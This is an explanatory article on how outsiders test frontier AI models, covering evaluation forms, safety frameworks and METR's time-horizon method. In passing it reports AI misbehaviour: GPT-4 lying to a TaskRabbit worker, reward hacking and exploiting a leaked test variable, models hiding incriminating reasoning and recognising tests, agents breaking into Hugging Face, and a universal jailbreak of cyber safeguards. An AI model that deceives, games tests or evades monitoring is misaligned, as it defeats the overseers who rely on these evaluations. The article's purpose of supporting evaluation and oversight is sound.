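# Three forms of external testing for frontier AI models: independent evaluations, methodology reviews and expert probing

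## What outside testing of frontier models is

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time, such as the largest models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Before release, the developer tests whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems, and whether it might act against the instructions of the people running it. In a third-party assessment, people outside the company examine the model or the developer's claims about it. Some bring their own tests, some check the tests the developer ran, and some are specialists who try the model on problems from their own field. As of autumn 2026 no law required developers to allow outside assessment, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, although the European Union's AI Act recommends that large developers do so.

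### How a developer decides on a release

Developers set their rules for releasing a model in a safety framework, a document that lists the abilities the company would consider dangerous and what it will do if a model has them. Twelve companies published or updated such a framework in 2025, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). For each dangerous ability, the framework sets a capability threshold, the level at which it requires stronger protections. The developer tests the model against these thresholds and, if the model crosses one, adds protections and then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, treats this judgment of remaining risk as a separate assessment in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025).

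GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, went through this sequence. OpenAI's framework sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the ability to speed up AI research itself. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes four tests for this threshold. One has 322 questions on troubleshooting virology experiments, written by virologists for the nonprofit SecureBio. OpenAI set the mark at 31%, about the score that one expert in five beats, and Astra scored 55.78%. After an adjustment for questions it refused to answer, Astra exceeded the mark on three of the four tests, so OpenAI treated it as High. It scored below the mark on each of four harder tests for Critical.

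In cybersecurity, by contrast, OpenAI placed Astra at Critical, a first for any of its models. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. OpenAI's staff gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and the goal of compromising it, then supervised only for safety and to validate the results. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on a version that lacked some of the normal protections, and after 12 more it had adapted the attack to the official release. OpenAI based the rating on this and other evidence.

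OpenAI then wrote an internal report on the protections it had built. Its Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation based on it, and the company's leadership decided that the protections were good enough for a public launch. On the day of release OpenAI published the system card, which describes the model's testing and safeguards. So a company can still release a model that has crossed a threshold. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies followed the same pattern in 2025, releasing models with extra protections because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

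### The basic terms

Safeguards are the trained refusals, filters, monitors and account controls meant to prevent misuse or harm. Suppose an ordinary user asks Astra for help with a failed experiment on a respiratory virus. The model may refuse, since OpenAI trained it to turn down dangerous biology requests. If it starts to answer, a fast filter flags the conversation as being about biology, and a second model checks the reply and can block it. Researchers whom OpenAI has vetted may get more help.

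Refusals make it harder to measure what a model can do. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions on what people usually learn only by working in a laboratory. Astra scored 63%, below the experts' 80%. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. The model's real ability presumably lies in between. The direct way to measure it is to test a helpful-only model, a version that the developer trains to answer any request, including harmful ones.

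Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance. If it is done poorly, the model scores low and seems safer than it is. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested models on a cyber range, a mock network for practising attacks. AISI raised the models' budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the largest budget, so a test that stopped at 10 million tokens would have substantially understated the models' abilities.

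A large part of elicitation is choosing the harness, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control code around a model while it does a task. A harness that records progress and retries failed steps may let a model finish a long job that it never completes with a simpler harness.

The chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Testers read it because the answer alone can leave out a good deal. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* describes how the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to get help with a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked whether it was a robot. Prompted to reason out loud, GPT-4 wrote that it should not reveal this and should make up an excuse, and then told the worker that it had a vision impairment. Chains of thought may be becoming less revealing, though. OpenAI found that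 Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought, and less likely to put incriminating information there.

### Why a developer's own tests may not settle the matter

Much of the testing still takes place inside the companies, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (November 2026). OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) cites self-confirmation and blind spots as reasons for external testing as well.

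A capability test leaves plenty of room for self-confirmation, or finding what one expected to find, because somebody has to choose the scoring and the pass mark. Whether Astra falls above or below the mark on the 60-question biology test depends on how the scorer counts refusals. OpenAI took the cautious reading. For three newer biology tests, it acknowledged that thresholds were difficult to set and chose preliminary ones with the help of internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. A team can make all of these choices in good faith and still lean in one direction, and someone who reads only the system card has little way of telling.

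A blind spot is an error that nobody on the team thinks to look for. In another of OpenAI's tests, the model had to pick which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without knowing how many did. The number was always one. Some interim versions of Astra worked this out from the name of a software variable in the test environment, which contained "single_true". OpenAI noticed this when reviewing the transcripts and is retiring the test, partly for that reason. It caught this flaw without outside help, so the reason to bring in outsiders is to find the flaws that a team with the same habits would keep missing.

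Developers also have a commercial interest in the result, because a crossed threshold costs them money and perhaps a delay while competitors go on selling. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and its attorney general alleged an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That is a plaintiff's claim about one company, but all developers share the underlying incentive, which matters most when no outsider can check the result. AISI's testers found an attack that got past the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, but AISI was unable to test the final configuration properly. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objected that this left the public with only OpenAI's word.

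The last reason is expertise. AI companies don't specialize in fields like virology, and NPR notes that specialists can think of ways to probe a model that its developers would not. For example, SecureBio developed OpenAI's main virology test.

Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, and that dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected before release. Outside teams face this problem too, and they have less control over the test conditions than the developer, which decides whether they get a helpful-only model, access to the chain of thought or advice on the best harness.

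### Who the assessors are

The field is small. Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, put it at a few dozen organisations worldwide when he spoke to NPR.

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is among the best-known outside testers. It is a nonprofit that studies how much a model can do on its own. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR has also published reviews of Anthropic's reports on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models, and one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems to find weaknesses. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers' intentions. SecureBio covers biology. Under one of the agreements that ITPro describes,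 Transluce, another nonprofit, is due to examine OpenAI's own alignment evaluations for gaps.

Irregular is a security company that tests whether models can find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware. It reported that it ran its Astra tests in sealed-off environments with no connection to the public internet.

Two government bodies, AISI in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States, do similar work. In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI credits the two with concrete improvements to its systems, after they worked on capability assessment and on safeguards against biological misuse. This is the developer's own account, but it suggests that the findings reached the engineers.

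Finally, developers bring in individual experts, who may not belong to any of these organisations. OpenAI invited 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists to a two-day workshop to work out how an expert might misuse a future model to create a new pathogen, and which tests would give warning of such misuse.

### From GPT-4 to the three forms

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts the same month. It brought in more than 50, from fields including chemistry, nuclear risk, law and education. OpenAI acknowledged that its selection was biased, since most of the experts had ties to English-speaking Western countries and many came from universities or industry.

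As part of this effort, OpenAI gave early access to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, which tested whether GPT-4 could replicate autonomously, meaning copy itself to new machines and gather resources without human help. ARC built a simple loop in which the model could run code, reason in writing and hand work to copies of itself. It then gave the model tasks that replication might involve, such as carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person, setting up a language model on a new server and hiding its traces on the current one. The TaskRabbit episode comes from these tests. ARC concluded from preliminary experiments that the versions it tested were ineffective at replicating autonomously.

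The finding was narrow because ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further for the task) and never had the final version, which could handle longer texts and in some cases solved problems better. OpenAI wrote in the system card that ARC would need to fine-tune and test the final version before anyone could judge the released model reliably.

ARC's evaluation team, which later became METR, did early work on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude that some people took for an audit. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, corrected this impression, saying that METR had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. The team had worked under non-disclosure agreements, with no right or duty to tell anyone outside the labs what it had found. Nobody had formally agreed that its findings would inform the decision to release, and it had lacked the access for a proper evaluation.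 The conditions missing from this work are a fair list of what an audit would require.

Access has improved since then. For GPT-5, in 2025, OpenAI let several organisations read the chain of thought, and those testing biology and cybersecurity tried the model both with and without its safeguards. In the same post, dated 19 November 2025, the company sorted its work with outsiders into three forms:

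- In an independent evaluation, an outside team tests the model with methods it chooses itself and reaches its own finding.
- In a methodology review, outsiders examine how the developer designed, ran and interpreted its own evaluations, without repeating them.
- In expert probing, which OpenAI calls "SME probing", subject-matter experts try the model on realistic tasks from their field and give structured judgements, usually by survey.

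Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo says the incident arose much earlier in development, so no test of a finished model could have caught it. That autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI began arranging for assessors to work inside their companies.

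## How the three forms differ

The three forms differ in how outside assessors and the developer divide the work. Four questions are enough to tell them apart: who sets the question the assessment should answer, who chooses the method, who runs and scores the experiment, and what the assessment produces. Assessors can carry out any of the three forms at the developer's offices or from their own.

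| Form | Who sets the question | Who chooses the method | Who runs the experiment | What comes out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent evaluation | The outside team, the developer, or both together | The outside team | The outside team | A measurement, with the team's own finding |
| Methodology review | The developer | The developer | The developer | A critique |
| Expert probing | The developer | The developer writes the survey; each expert picks the tasks | The expert | A judgement |

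An evaluation is independent mainly because the outside team decides how to answer the question, though the developer may pose it. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, it used its own suite of software tasks and did its own analysis. OpenAI supplied the final model, a second version that METR calls "railfree", access to the raw chain of thought, and a guide to setting up the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI's communications and legal teams also had to approve METR's post, so the developer had some influence even in this fairly clear case of an independent evaluation.

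In a methodology review, the developer designs and runs the tests, and outside reviewers critique them. The reviewers make recommendations, which the developer can adopt or decline. OpenAI chose this form for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, because few outsiders had the infrastructure to run the tests themselves.

In expert probing, the developer and the outside experts each choose part of the method. OpenAI asked biology specialists to try their own scenarios on helpful-only versions of two of its models. The specialists then scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice. OpenAI chose the subject and the survey, while the specialists chose the questions and judged the answers.

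An expert's score is a different kind of evidence from a benchmark result. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) defines an automated evaluation as a repeatable test that scores each item without direct human judgement, often with another language model as the scorer. In expert probing, the data are human judgements. Two virologists may rate the same answer differently, and no answer key can settle who is right.

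### The Frontier Model Forum's scheme

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (August 2025), published three months before OpenAI's list, divides the field differently. It sorts assessments by purpose. Confirmation checks the developer's own work. Robustness assessment examines the same safety claims by other methods. Supplementation provides expertise or staff that the developer lacks.

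| Function | Activity | What the outsiders do | Nearest form in OpenAI's list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confirmation | Replication testing | Re-run the developer's tests | None |
| Confirmation | Methodology review | Examine the design of the tests | Methodology review |
| Confirmation | Holistic review | Examine the whole argument from evidence to a conclusion about risk | None |
| Robustness | Open-ended assessment | Apply methods of their own | Independent evaluation |
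| Robustness | Adversarial testing | Try to break the safeguards | None; OpenAI lists red teaming separately |
| Supplementation | Specialist help and extra capacity | Design or run tests for the developer's use | Expert probing, in part |

The three kinds of confirmation catch different errors. Suppose a developer reports that its model scored just below the threshold for dangerous help with biological weapons. In replication testing, outsiders rerun the same questions with the same prompts and scoring to see whether they get the same score. They may find a bug in the scoring code, or find that a small change in the wording of the prompts changes the result. But if the questions only cover general microbiology, the outsiders will reproduce a score that has little to do with weapons.

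A methodology review is meant to catch that flaw, a lack of construct validity, which means that the test does not measure the ability it is said to measure. But the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that such a review cannot catch mistakes that emerge only when somebody runs the test. Even a sound test, correctly run, may not justify the developer's conclusion. For example, a model that fails to design a pathogen unaided might still help a trained biologist a good deal. A holistic review looks for such gaps between the test results and the conclusion.

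The Forum and OpenAI's playbook of May 2026 use "robustness" differently. The Forum calls a conclusion robust if it holds up when somebody tests it in another way, while the playbook calls safeguards robust if they withstand attack. The Forum would therefore count an open-ended assessment of a model's skill at virology as a robustness assessment, even though it involves no attack.

OpenAI's list only partly matches the Frontier Model Forum's scheme. Both include methodology review, although OpenAI's reviewers for gpt-oss went slightly beyond the Forum's definition by commenting on results as well as methods. Independent evaluation corresponds to the Forum's open-ended assessment, except that the Forum would also accept assessors from inside the company if they are sufficiently independent of the teams that ran the original tests. Work by these internal assessors may be useful, but it is not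 third-party assessment.

Expert probing belongs partly under what the Forum calls supplementation and partly under what it calls robustness. The Forum describes supplementation as less about evaluating safety claims than about designing tailored tests or adding capacity. A clear example is the work of Goodfire, one of the four organisations that OpenAI brought in during autumn 2026. Goodfire is to analyse models during training, and its "primary audience", according to ITPro, is OpenAI's own researchers. The biology experts also supplied knowledge that OpenAI lacked. But OpenAI says that they stress-tested its claims about how far the model could help a novice, using workflows they devised, which is close to what the Forum means by robustness.

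Three of the Forum's activities have no counterpart among OpenAI's three forms. One of them, holistic review, has become quite prominent. METR's reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports are examples, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions several over the previous year. These reviews assess Anthropic's overall conclusion about risk, which a reader who knew only OpenAI's list might miss by classifying them as methodology reviews.

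The vocabulary varies even more outside these two schemes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true, and "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model or of the organisation behind it. It defines an assessment as involving one or both, and an audit as a systematic assessment based on deep access to non-public information. Under these definitions, a methodology review is an evaluation. OpenAI's playbook glossary instead reserves "evaluation" for a particular test or measurement, and uses "assessment" for the broader judgement about whether the evidence supports a claim. So when a company announces an "external evaluation", readers cannot tell from the term alone whether anyone outside the company tested the model.

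### Cases on the boundary

Real engagements often mix the answers to the four questions. In those cases, the label matters because it shows readers which parts of the work an outsider has checked.

OpenAI names SecureBio's virology test among the benchmarks in its independent evaluations. But for Astra, OpenAI ran the test itself, set the pass mark and handled the refusals. By the four questions, that was an internal test with questions written by outsiders, so it belongs to none of the three forms. The reader can infer that OpenAI did not write the questions to suit its model, but nobody outside the company has checked the elicitation or the scoring.

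Scoring can greatly affect the result of an evaluation. GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model, initially had an estimated time horizon of roughly 13 hours on METR's tasks. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, in which the model exploited the task or its scorer instead of doing the work. OpenAI recounts in the playbook that the estimate fell to about 6 hours without those successes. If a developer had run the same tasks itself, it would have decided which successes to exclude.

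An organization that runs its own benchmark is doing an independent evaluation, and it can also protect the test. SecureBio shares some of its tasks with nobody and regularly compares a model's results on them with its results on the rest. A gap may mean that the model was trained on some of the shared tasks. When SecureBio runs private tests for developers, it withholds the solutions and reports only summary statistics, so that developers cannot train towards particular questions.

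Replication is when an outsider re-runs the developer's own test. An independent party does the hands-on work, and a press release could easily present it as an independent evaluation, but the developer chose the method. A matching result shows that the number is reproducible, but gives no evidence that the test was the right one. Two matching results from the same test are also weaker evidence than matching results from two different tests.

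Published ratings of developers partly separate these activities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores third-party vetting of a company's protocols separately from third-party replication of its evaluations. One company got 10% for vetting and 25% for replication. It received the replication score for committing to external red teaming, although it had not committed to having outsiders conduct or audit its benchmarks and uplift studies. That score seems generous, since attacking a model's safeguards does not replicate the company's own evaluations.

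Red teaming is also easy to confuse with expert probing, because the same virologist might do either. OpenAI separates them by purpose. Red teaming is meant to stress-test specific safeguards in detail and provide data for building further tests, while expert probing feeds into OpenAI's assessment of what the model can do. The purpose usually determines which version of the model is used. Red teamers testing whether safeguards hold need a version that has them, while the biology experts, who were judging ability, used a helpful-only model. The purposes overlap somewhat, since OpenAI also says that expert probing informs its view of "associated safeguards".

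When outsiders choose and carry out their own attacks, red teaming meets the four-question definition of an independent evaluation, in this case of safeguards, though OpenAI leaves it off its list. A successful attack is stronger evidence about the safeguards than a failed one. Brundage and colleagues make this point about penetration testing, in which a company hires experts to break into its systems. If the testers get in easily, the defences are unlikely to stop real attackers of similar skill, but a real attacker might still succeed where the testers failed. An expert's survey score, by contrast, is an estimate that can be wrong in either direction, and a high rating for "novice uplift" does not show that any novice has succeeded.

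A controlled trial with human participants can show how much a model helps people complete a task. Researchers randomly assign people to work with the model or with only the tools they would otherwise have, then compare the share of each group that completes the task. In an invented example, if 12 of 50 people succeeded with the model and 6 of 50 without it, the uplift would be 12 percentage points (24% minus 12%). With groups this small, chance could easily account for the gap.

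Such a trial is an independent evaluation if an outside team designs and runs it. If the developer writes the protocol and pays a contractor to carry it out, the Forum would call it supplementation. The result may be equally accurate either way, but with a contractor the developer has chosen the task, the participants and the standard for success. Neither version is expert probing, even when the subject is biology and specialists grade the work, because the trial measures the participants' performance rather than asking them to judge the model. At least one trial has tested novices in a real laboratory, and it bears directly on how far to trust the experts' estimates.

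The last case is an outside team that applies its own method to a question from the developer. For example, AISI successfully attacked the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.5 using malicious requests that OpenAI provided and that the safeguards were supposed to block. According to OpenAI, the attack was a universal jailbreak, a single pattern that works across many requests, and AISI's red teamers used Codex to build a harness that applied it automatically throughout a conversation. This was an independent evaluation because AISI devised and ran the attack. OpenAI's choice of requests did little to weaken the finding, since the safeguards failed on requests that OpenAI itself expected them to block. The choice would have mattered far more if AISI had found nothing, because that result would not have covered requests that OpenAI had not thought of.

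The same reasoning applies to the assessors now working inside OpenAI. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them or their successors under control. The pilot covers four areas, including whether training encourages subversion and whether reasoning about it would be detectable. The team will work under what Apollo calls scoped rules of access. If it chooses its own tests, this will be an independent evaluation, but a reassuring result would apply only within that scope.

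Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a project that is harder to classify because it may combine two of the forms. During six weeks on site, Transluce's staff will "review and investigate" OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations to learn how well they capture behaviours like deception and manipulation. Reading the test designs and records would be a methodology review. If Transluce also builds its own tests to find deception that OpenAI's tests miss, that part will be an independent evaluation. The review could allow Transluce to report that OpenAI's tests seem likely to miss something, while the evaluation could allow it to report that they did.

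### Three kinds of claim

What a test is supposed to show also matters. OpenAI's playbook distinguishes three claims: that a model can do something when testers try hard to bring it out, that its safeguards withstand a certain kind of attack, and that one model outperforms another under the same conditions. Each claim needs a different setup, and a test that works well for one can work poorly for another.

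To support a claim about capability, testers should use the strongest credible setup, with the tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably have. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, they should report it as a lower bound on the model's capability. A low success rate is not necessarily reassuring, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt costs $50 and one in 20 succeeds, the expected cost of a success is $1,000, which the attacker may easily be able to afford. OpenAI recommends that testers consider the expected cost per success alongside the success rate.

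To compare models under equal conditions, testers fix the tasks, scoring and budget, and use either one harness for every model or a small set of harnesses chosen in advance. OpenAI gives METR's time horizons as an example. When METR enlarged its task suite and moved to new testing software, it retested models under the new setup so that a change in the measurement would not be mistaken for a change in the models.

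Comparing models fairly can conflict with measuring the most each model can do. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's cyber ranges when its harness used compaction, a way of preserving the relevant context during a long task. A shared harness without compaction would treat every model alike but understate what GPT-5.5 could do. OpenAI acknowledges that a harness tailored to each model and task would be ideal but is currently impractical. Even a fair ranking of models is therefore weak evidence that any of them falls below a capability threshold.

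To test safeguards, evaluators have to decide whom the safeguards are meant to stop. To support a claim that the safeguards withstand experts, evaluators need to try the best attack an expert could mount within a stated budget, including any custom harness. A test with simple prompts shows only whether the safeguards withstand simple prompts. Too generous a budget makes the danger look more likely or more severe than it is.

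The kind of claim also affects what the three forms can contribute. An independent team can in principle test all three claims if it gets the right version of the model. A methodology reviewer has to know which claim the developer is making before calling the harness a flaw, because a plain harness may suit a comparison but spoil a capability test. Expert probing of a helpful-only model tests only capability, so the experts' scores are not evidence about the public product, which has safeguards.

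OpenAI deliberately left a fourth kind of claim, about misalignment, out of the playbook. Such claims concern what a model tends to do, such as whether it deceives users without being asked to. The playbook does not try to resolve how third parties should test this, partly because it is unclear how the choice of harness affects the result. The omission has become more awkward since May 2026. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the November announcement of its work with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, puts alignment first among the subjects the assessors will examine, ahead of safeguards and monitoring.

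Strong elicitation is hard to apply to such claims, because a tester who pushes a model hard enough may provoke behaviour that would almost never occur in ordinary use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes how the company combines fixed tests with observations from real use and with AI agents that try to provoke misbehaviour, because nobody can test a model in every situation it might encounter. OpenAI found that models prone to "metagaming", which roughly means reasoning about how someone might be testing or grading them, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This is the opposite of what one would expect, and it means that the tests made these models look worse on this point than they were.

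## Independent capability evaluations

An independent capability evaluation tests a claim that the result could contradict. In 2025 METR concluded that models slightly better than GPT-5 were unlikely to automate AI research, or to copy themselves and operate outside human control. After OpenAI built GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR tested the claim that this model was only a small step beyond GPT-5. It estimated the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which it should succeed half the time, at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. This was in line with the trend of earlier models and so did not contradict the claim, whereas an estimate of 20 hours would have put it in serious doubt.

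The time horizon is a useful example of how an outside team turns such a claim into a number, because METR publishes its method in detail, including its mistakes.

### Access and tasks

The claim determines what the team needs from the developer. A capability test usually requires a helpful-only model, advice on the harness and access to the chain of thought. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave outside testers early checkpoints (versions saved during development), some of its own test results and, where needed, zero data retention, meaning it kept no copy of what they sent. METR also requires zero data retention when it runs its private tasks on open models that other companies host, because a stored task could end up in training data.

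*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon with 170 tasks from three collections. The 66 shortest are single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Another 97 take between a minute and 30 hours. In one, which takes about 56 minutes, the model has to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then write a program that does it. The last seven are eight-hour research engineering problems. A computer can score all 170 tasks.

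To find out how long the tasks take people, METR paid skilled professionals to attempt them. The professionals had about five years of relevant experience on average and made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. Where several people completed a task, METR used the geometric mean of their times, which limits the influence of one very slow attempt. For 21 tasks without a human time, the researchers estimated one.

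These people were new to the code they worked on. Kwa and colleagues also timed contractors on problems from METR's own software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A "two-hour task" therefore takes two hours for a capable newcomer, such as a freelancer in the first week, but someone who knows the project might finish it in 20 minutes.

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the collection to 228 tasks and increased the number that take humans eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. It had measured human times for only five of those 31. The rest are estimates, so the human data are sparsest at the task lengths that matter most for the newest models.

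### Running and scoring the tests

METR first tries the model on a small development set. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the team uses this stage to choose a harness and fix problems that would make the model fail for irrelevant reasons, such as a tool it cannot call properly. The team then runs the model on a separate, larger test set. Keeping the two sets apart prevents the team from tuning the harness to the test tasks.

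The model gets six independent runs at each task, up to a limit on tokens and time. METR says these runs, roughly 1,000 in total, should take about a day, but the whole evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks because the infrastructure breaks or tasks need repair.

METR scores each run as a success or a failure. Many tasks have only these two outcomes, and for the rest METR sets a pass mark based on human performance. On the eight-hour research problems, for example, the model passes if it reaches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

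Automatic scoring cannot show whether the model did the work, so people have to read the transcripts. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag runs that may involve reward hacking. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to change the scores. METR also checks whether the model had enough tokens to finish, and calculates the time horizon after these checks are complete.

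### The fitted curve

At this point METR has two numbers for every task, namely how long it takes a person and how often the model succeeded. It fits an S-shaped curve to them:

p(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and h is the model's 50% time horizon in the same units. The slope β describes how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. When a task is as long as the horizon (t = h), the expression inside σ is zero, so the predicted success rate is σ(0) = 50%.

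Because the curve uses the logarithm of task length, each doubling of length multiplies the odds of failure by the same factor, e^β, where β is the slope. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope of roughly 0.6 for the original tasks, so each doubling makes the odds of failure about 1.8 times as high.

For each model, METR finds the values of h and β that make the observed results most likely. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks. Otherwise, 20 variations on one problem could dominate the result.

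The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. A success rate of 80% means odds of four to one, and σ(x) equals 0.8 when x is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.386. So the task length t₈₀ at which the model should succeed 80% of the time satisfies

β(log₂ h − log₂ t₈₀) = 1.386

and therefore

t₈₀ = h / 2^(1.386/β)

Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, has a 50% horizon of 719 minutes (11 hours 59 minutes), according to METR (2026). With the average slope of 0.6, the divisor is 2^2.31, or about 5, and the 80% horizon would be about 145 minutes. But Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the published figure, taken from METR's data file, as only about 70 minutes. Since 719 divided by 70 is 10.3, the slope for this model must be about 0.41.

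A slope of 0.41 is fairly shallow. It implies that Opus 4.6 would still complete about 40% of 24-hour tasks, but would fail about one half-hour task in eight. (METR's 2026 posts write the curve with natural logarithms, which turns 0.41 into about 0.6, so slopes from different posts are not directly comparable.)

The 80% horizon is often more useful for deciding what to hand over to a model, but it is not a separate measurement. According to a post for METR (2026) by a researcher who co-wrote the original paper, the curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it cannot fit the easy and hard tasks separately. Improvement on the hardest tasks can therefore lower a model's 80% horizon.

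The 50% horizon can behave just as oddly, falling even when a model's results are strictly better. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. The fitted curve predicts near-perfect results on very short tasks, so occasional failures on them make the best fit shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon.

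### How precise the estimate is

METR calculates the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means drawing new samples from its task families, tasks and runs, and refitting the curve each time. For Opus 4.6, the 95% interval runs from about 5 hours to 61 hours. METR's January post describes similar uncertainty about the earlier Claude Opus 4.5, then estimated at 4 hours 49 minutes, and says the true value could be 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

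METR attributes most of this uncertainty to the choice of tasks, but choices in the analysis also matter. Fitting other reasonable curves lowers the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. Errors in the human times have a similar effect. METR estimates that one person's time on a task can easily be off by a factor of three in either direction, and the tasks that look longest are probably the ones whose times are too high. A rough correction for this lowers Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about 7 hours 40 minutes. All these values fall inside the published interval, but most are below the headline figure, so "12 hours" probably overstates the model's ability somewhat.

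METR is more confident in the trend across models than in any single estimate. If the tasks are too easy, they are too easy for every model, so the ratio between two models' estimates changes less than either estimate. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. But the recent trend also depends on the tasks. For models since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on the original tasks and 131 days on the enlarged collection.

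The method now has too few long tasks. METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable, and Metavert notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person that long. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview came out at about 17 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. It was the last model METR added to its chart, in May 2026. METR published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June and lists a report on Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September 2026, done in partnership with Anthropic. In autumn 2026 it also published an assessment of AI research and development at Anthropic, which examined how much automation speeds up the company's own progress. Such an assessment doesn't require a stock of unsolved test tasks, but outsiders need far more internal information to carry it out.

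People also misread horizons. A horizon measures task length by how long people take, not by how long a model can work alone, and models usually finish these tasks several times faster than people do. Horizons also differ between kinds of work. METR found that horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning. Even within software, a 12-hour horizon does not mean that an employer can hand over all work shorter than 12 hours, because half the attempts at the longest of those tasks would fail, and some jobs are only worth automating at a success rate of 98% or more.

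### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, the set of troubleshooting questions that OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra, takes a much simpler approach. Its result is the percentage of correct answers, and it compares models with people by score instead of time.

Astra scored 55.78%, against an expert-based pass mark of 31%. Treating the 322 questions as independent gives a sampling error of about 5 percentage points in either direction, so Astra would very likely still have scored far above the mark on a different set of similar questions. METR's estimates are much less precise than this at the long end of its scale.

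The score is good evidence of what the model knows, but weaker evidence of what it can get done. A model that explains why an experiment failed has shown knowledge that is hard to find in textbooks, but it has not planned a project over several weeks or recovered from its own mistakes, which METR's longer tasks at least partly require. The comparison with experts also does not show whether the model gives meaningful help to novices, which is the question in OpenAI's framework. A novice might not know what to ask, or might be unable to carry out good advice.

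The time horizon measures whether a model can complete a job from start to finish, but only where a computer can check the result, which in practice mostly means software. A developer cannot simply apply METR's method to laboratory work to assess biological risk, so question-based tests are likely to remain important in biology even though they measure only part of the relevant ability.

### What successes and failures show

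If a model completes an eight-hour task and the transcript shows that it did the work properly, that one success is enough to show that the model can do the task. Measuring how reliably it does so takes more runs.

A model that fails a task may lack the ability, but it may also have run out of tokens, refused, lost track of earlier steps because of a poor harness, or failed on purpose. The task itself may be impossible because a file is missing. A failure is therefore evidence only about what the model can do under that particular setup, and it is weaker evidence than people tend to assume.

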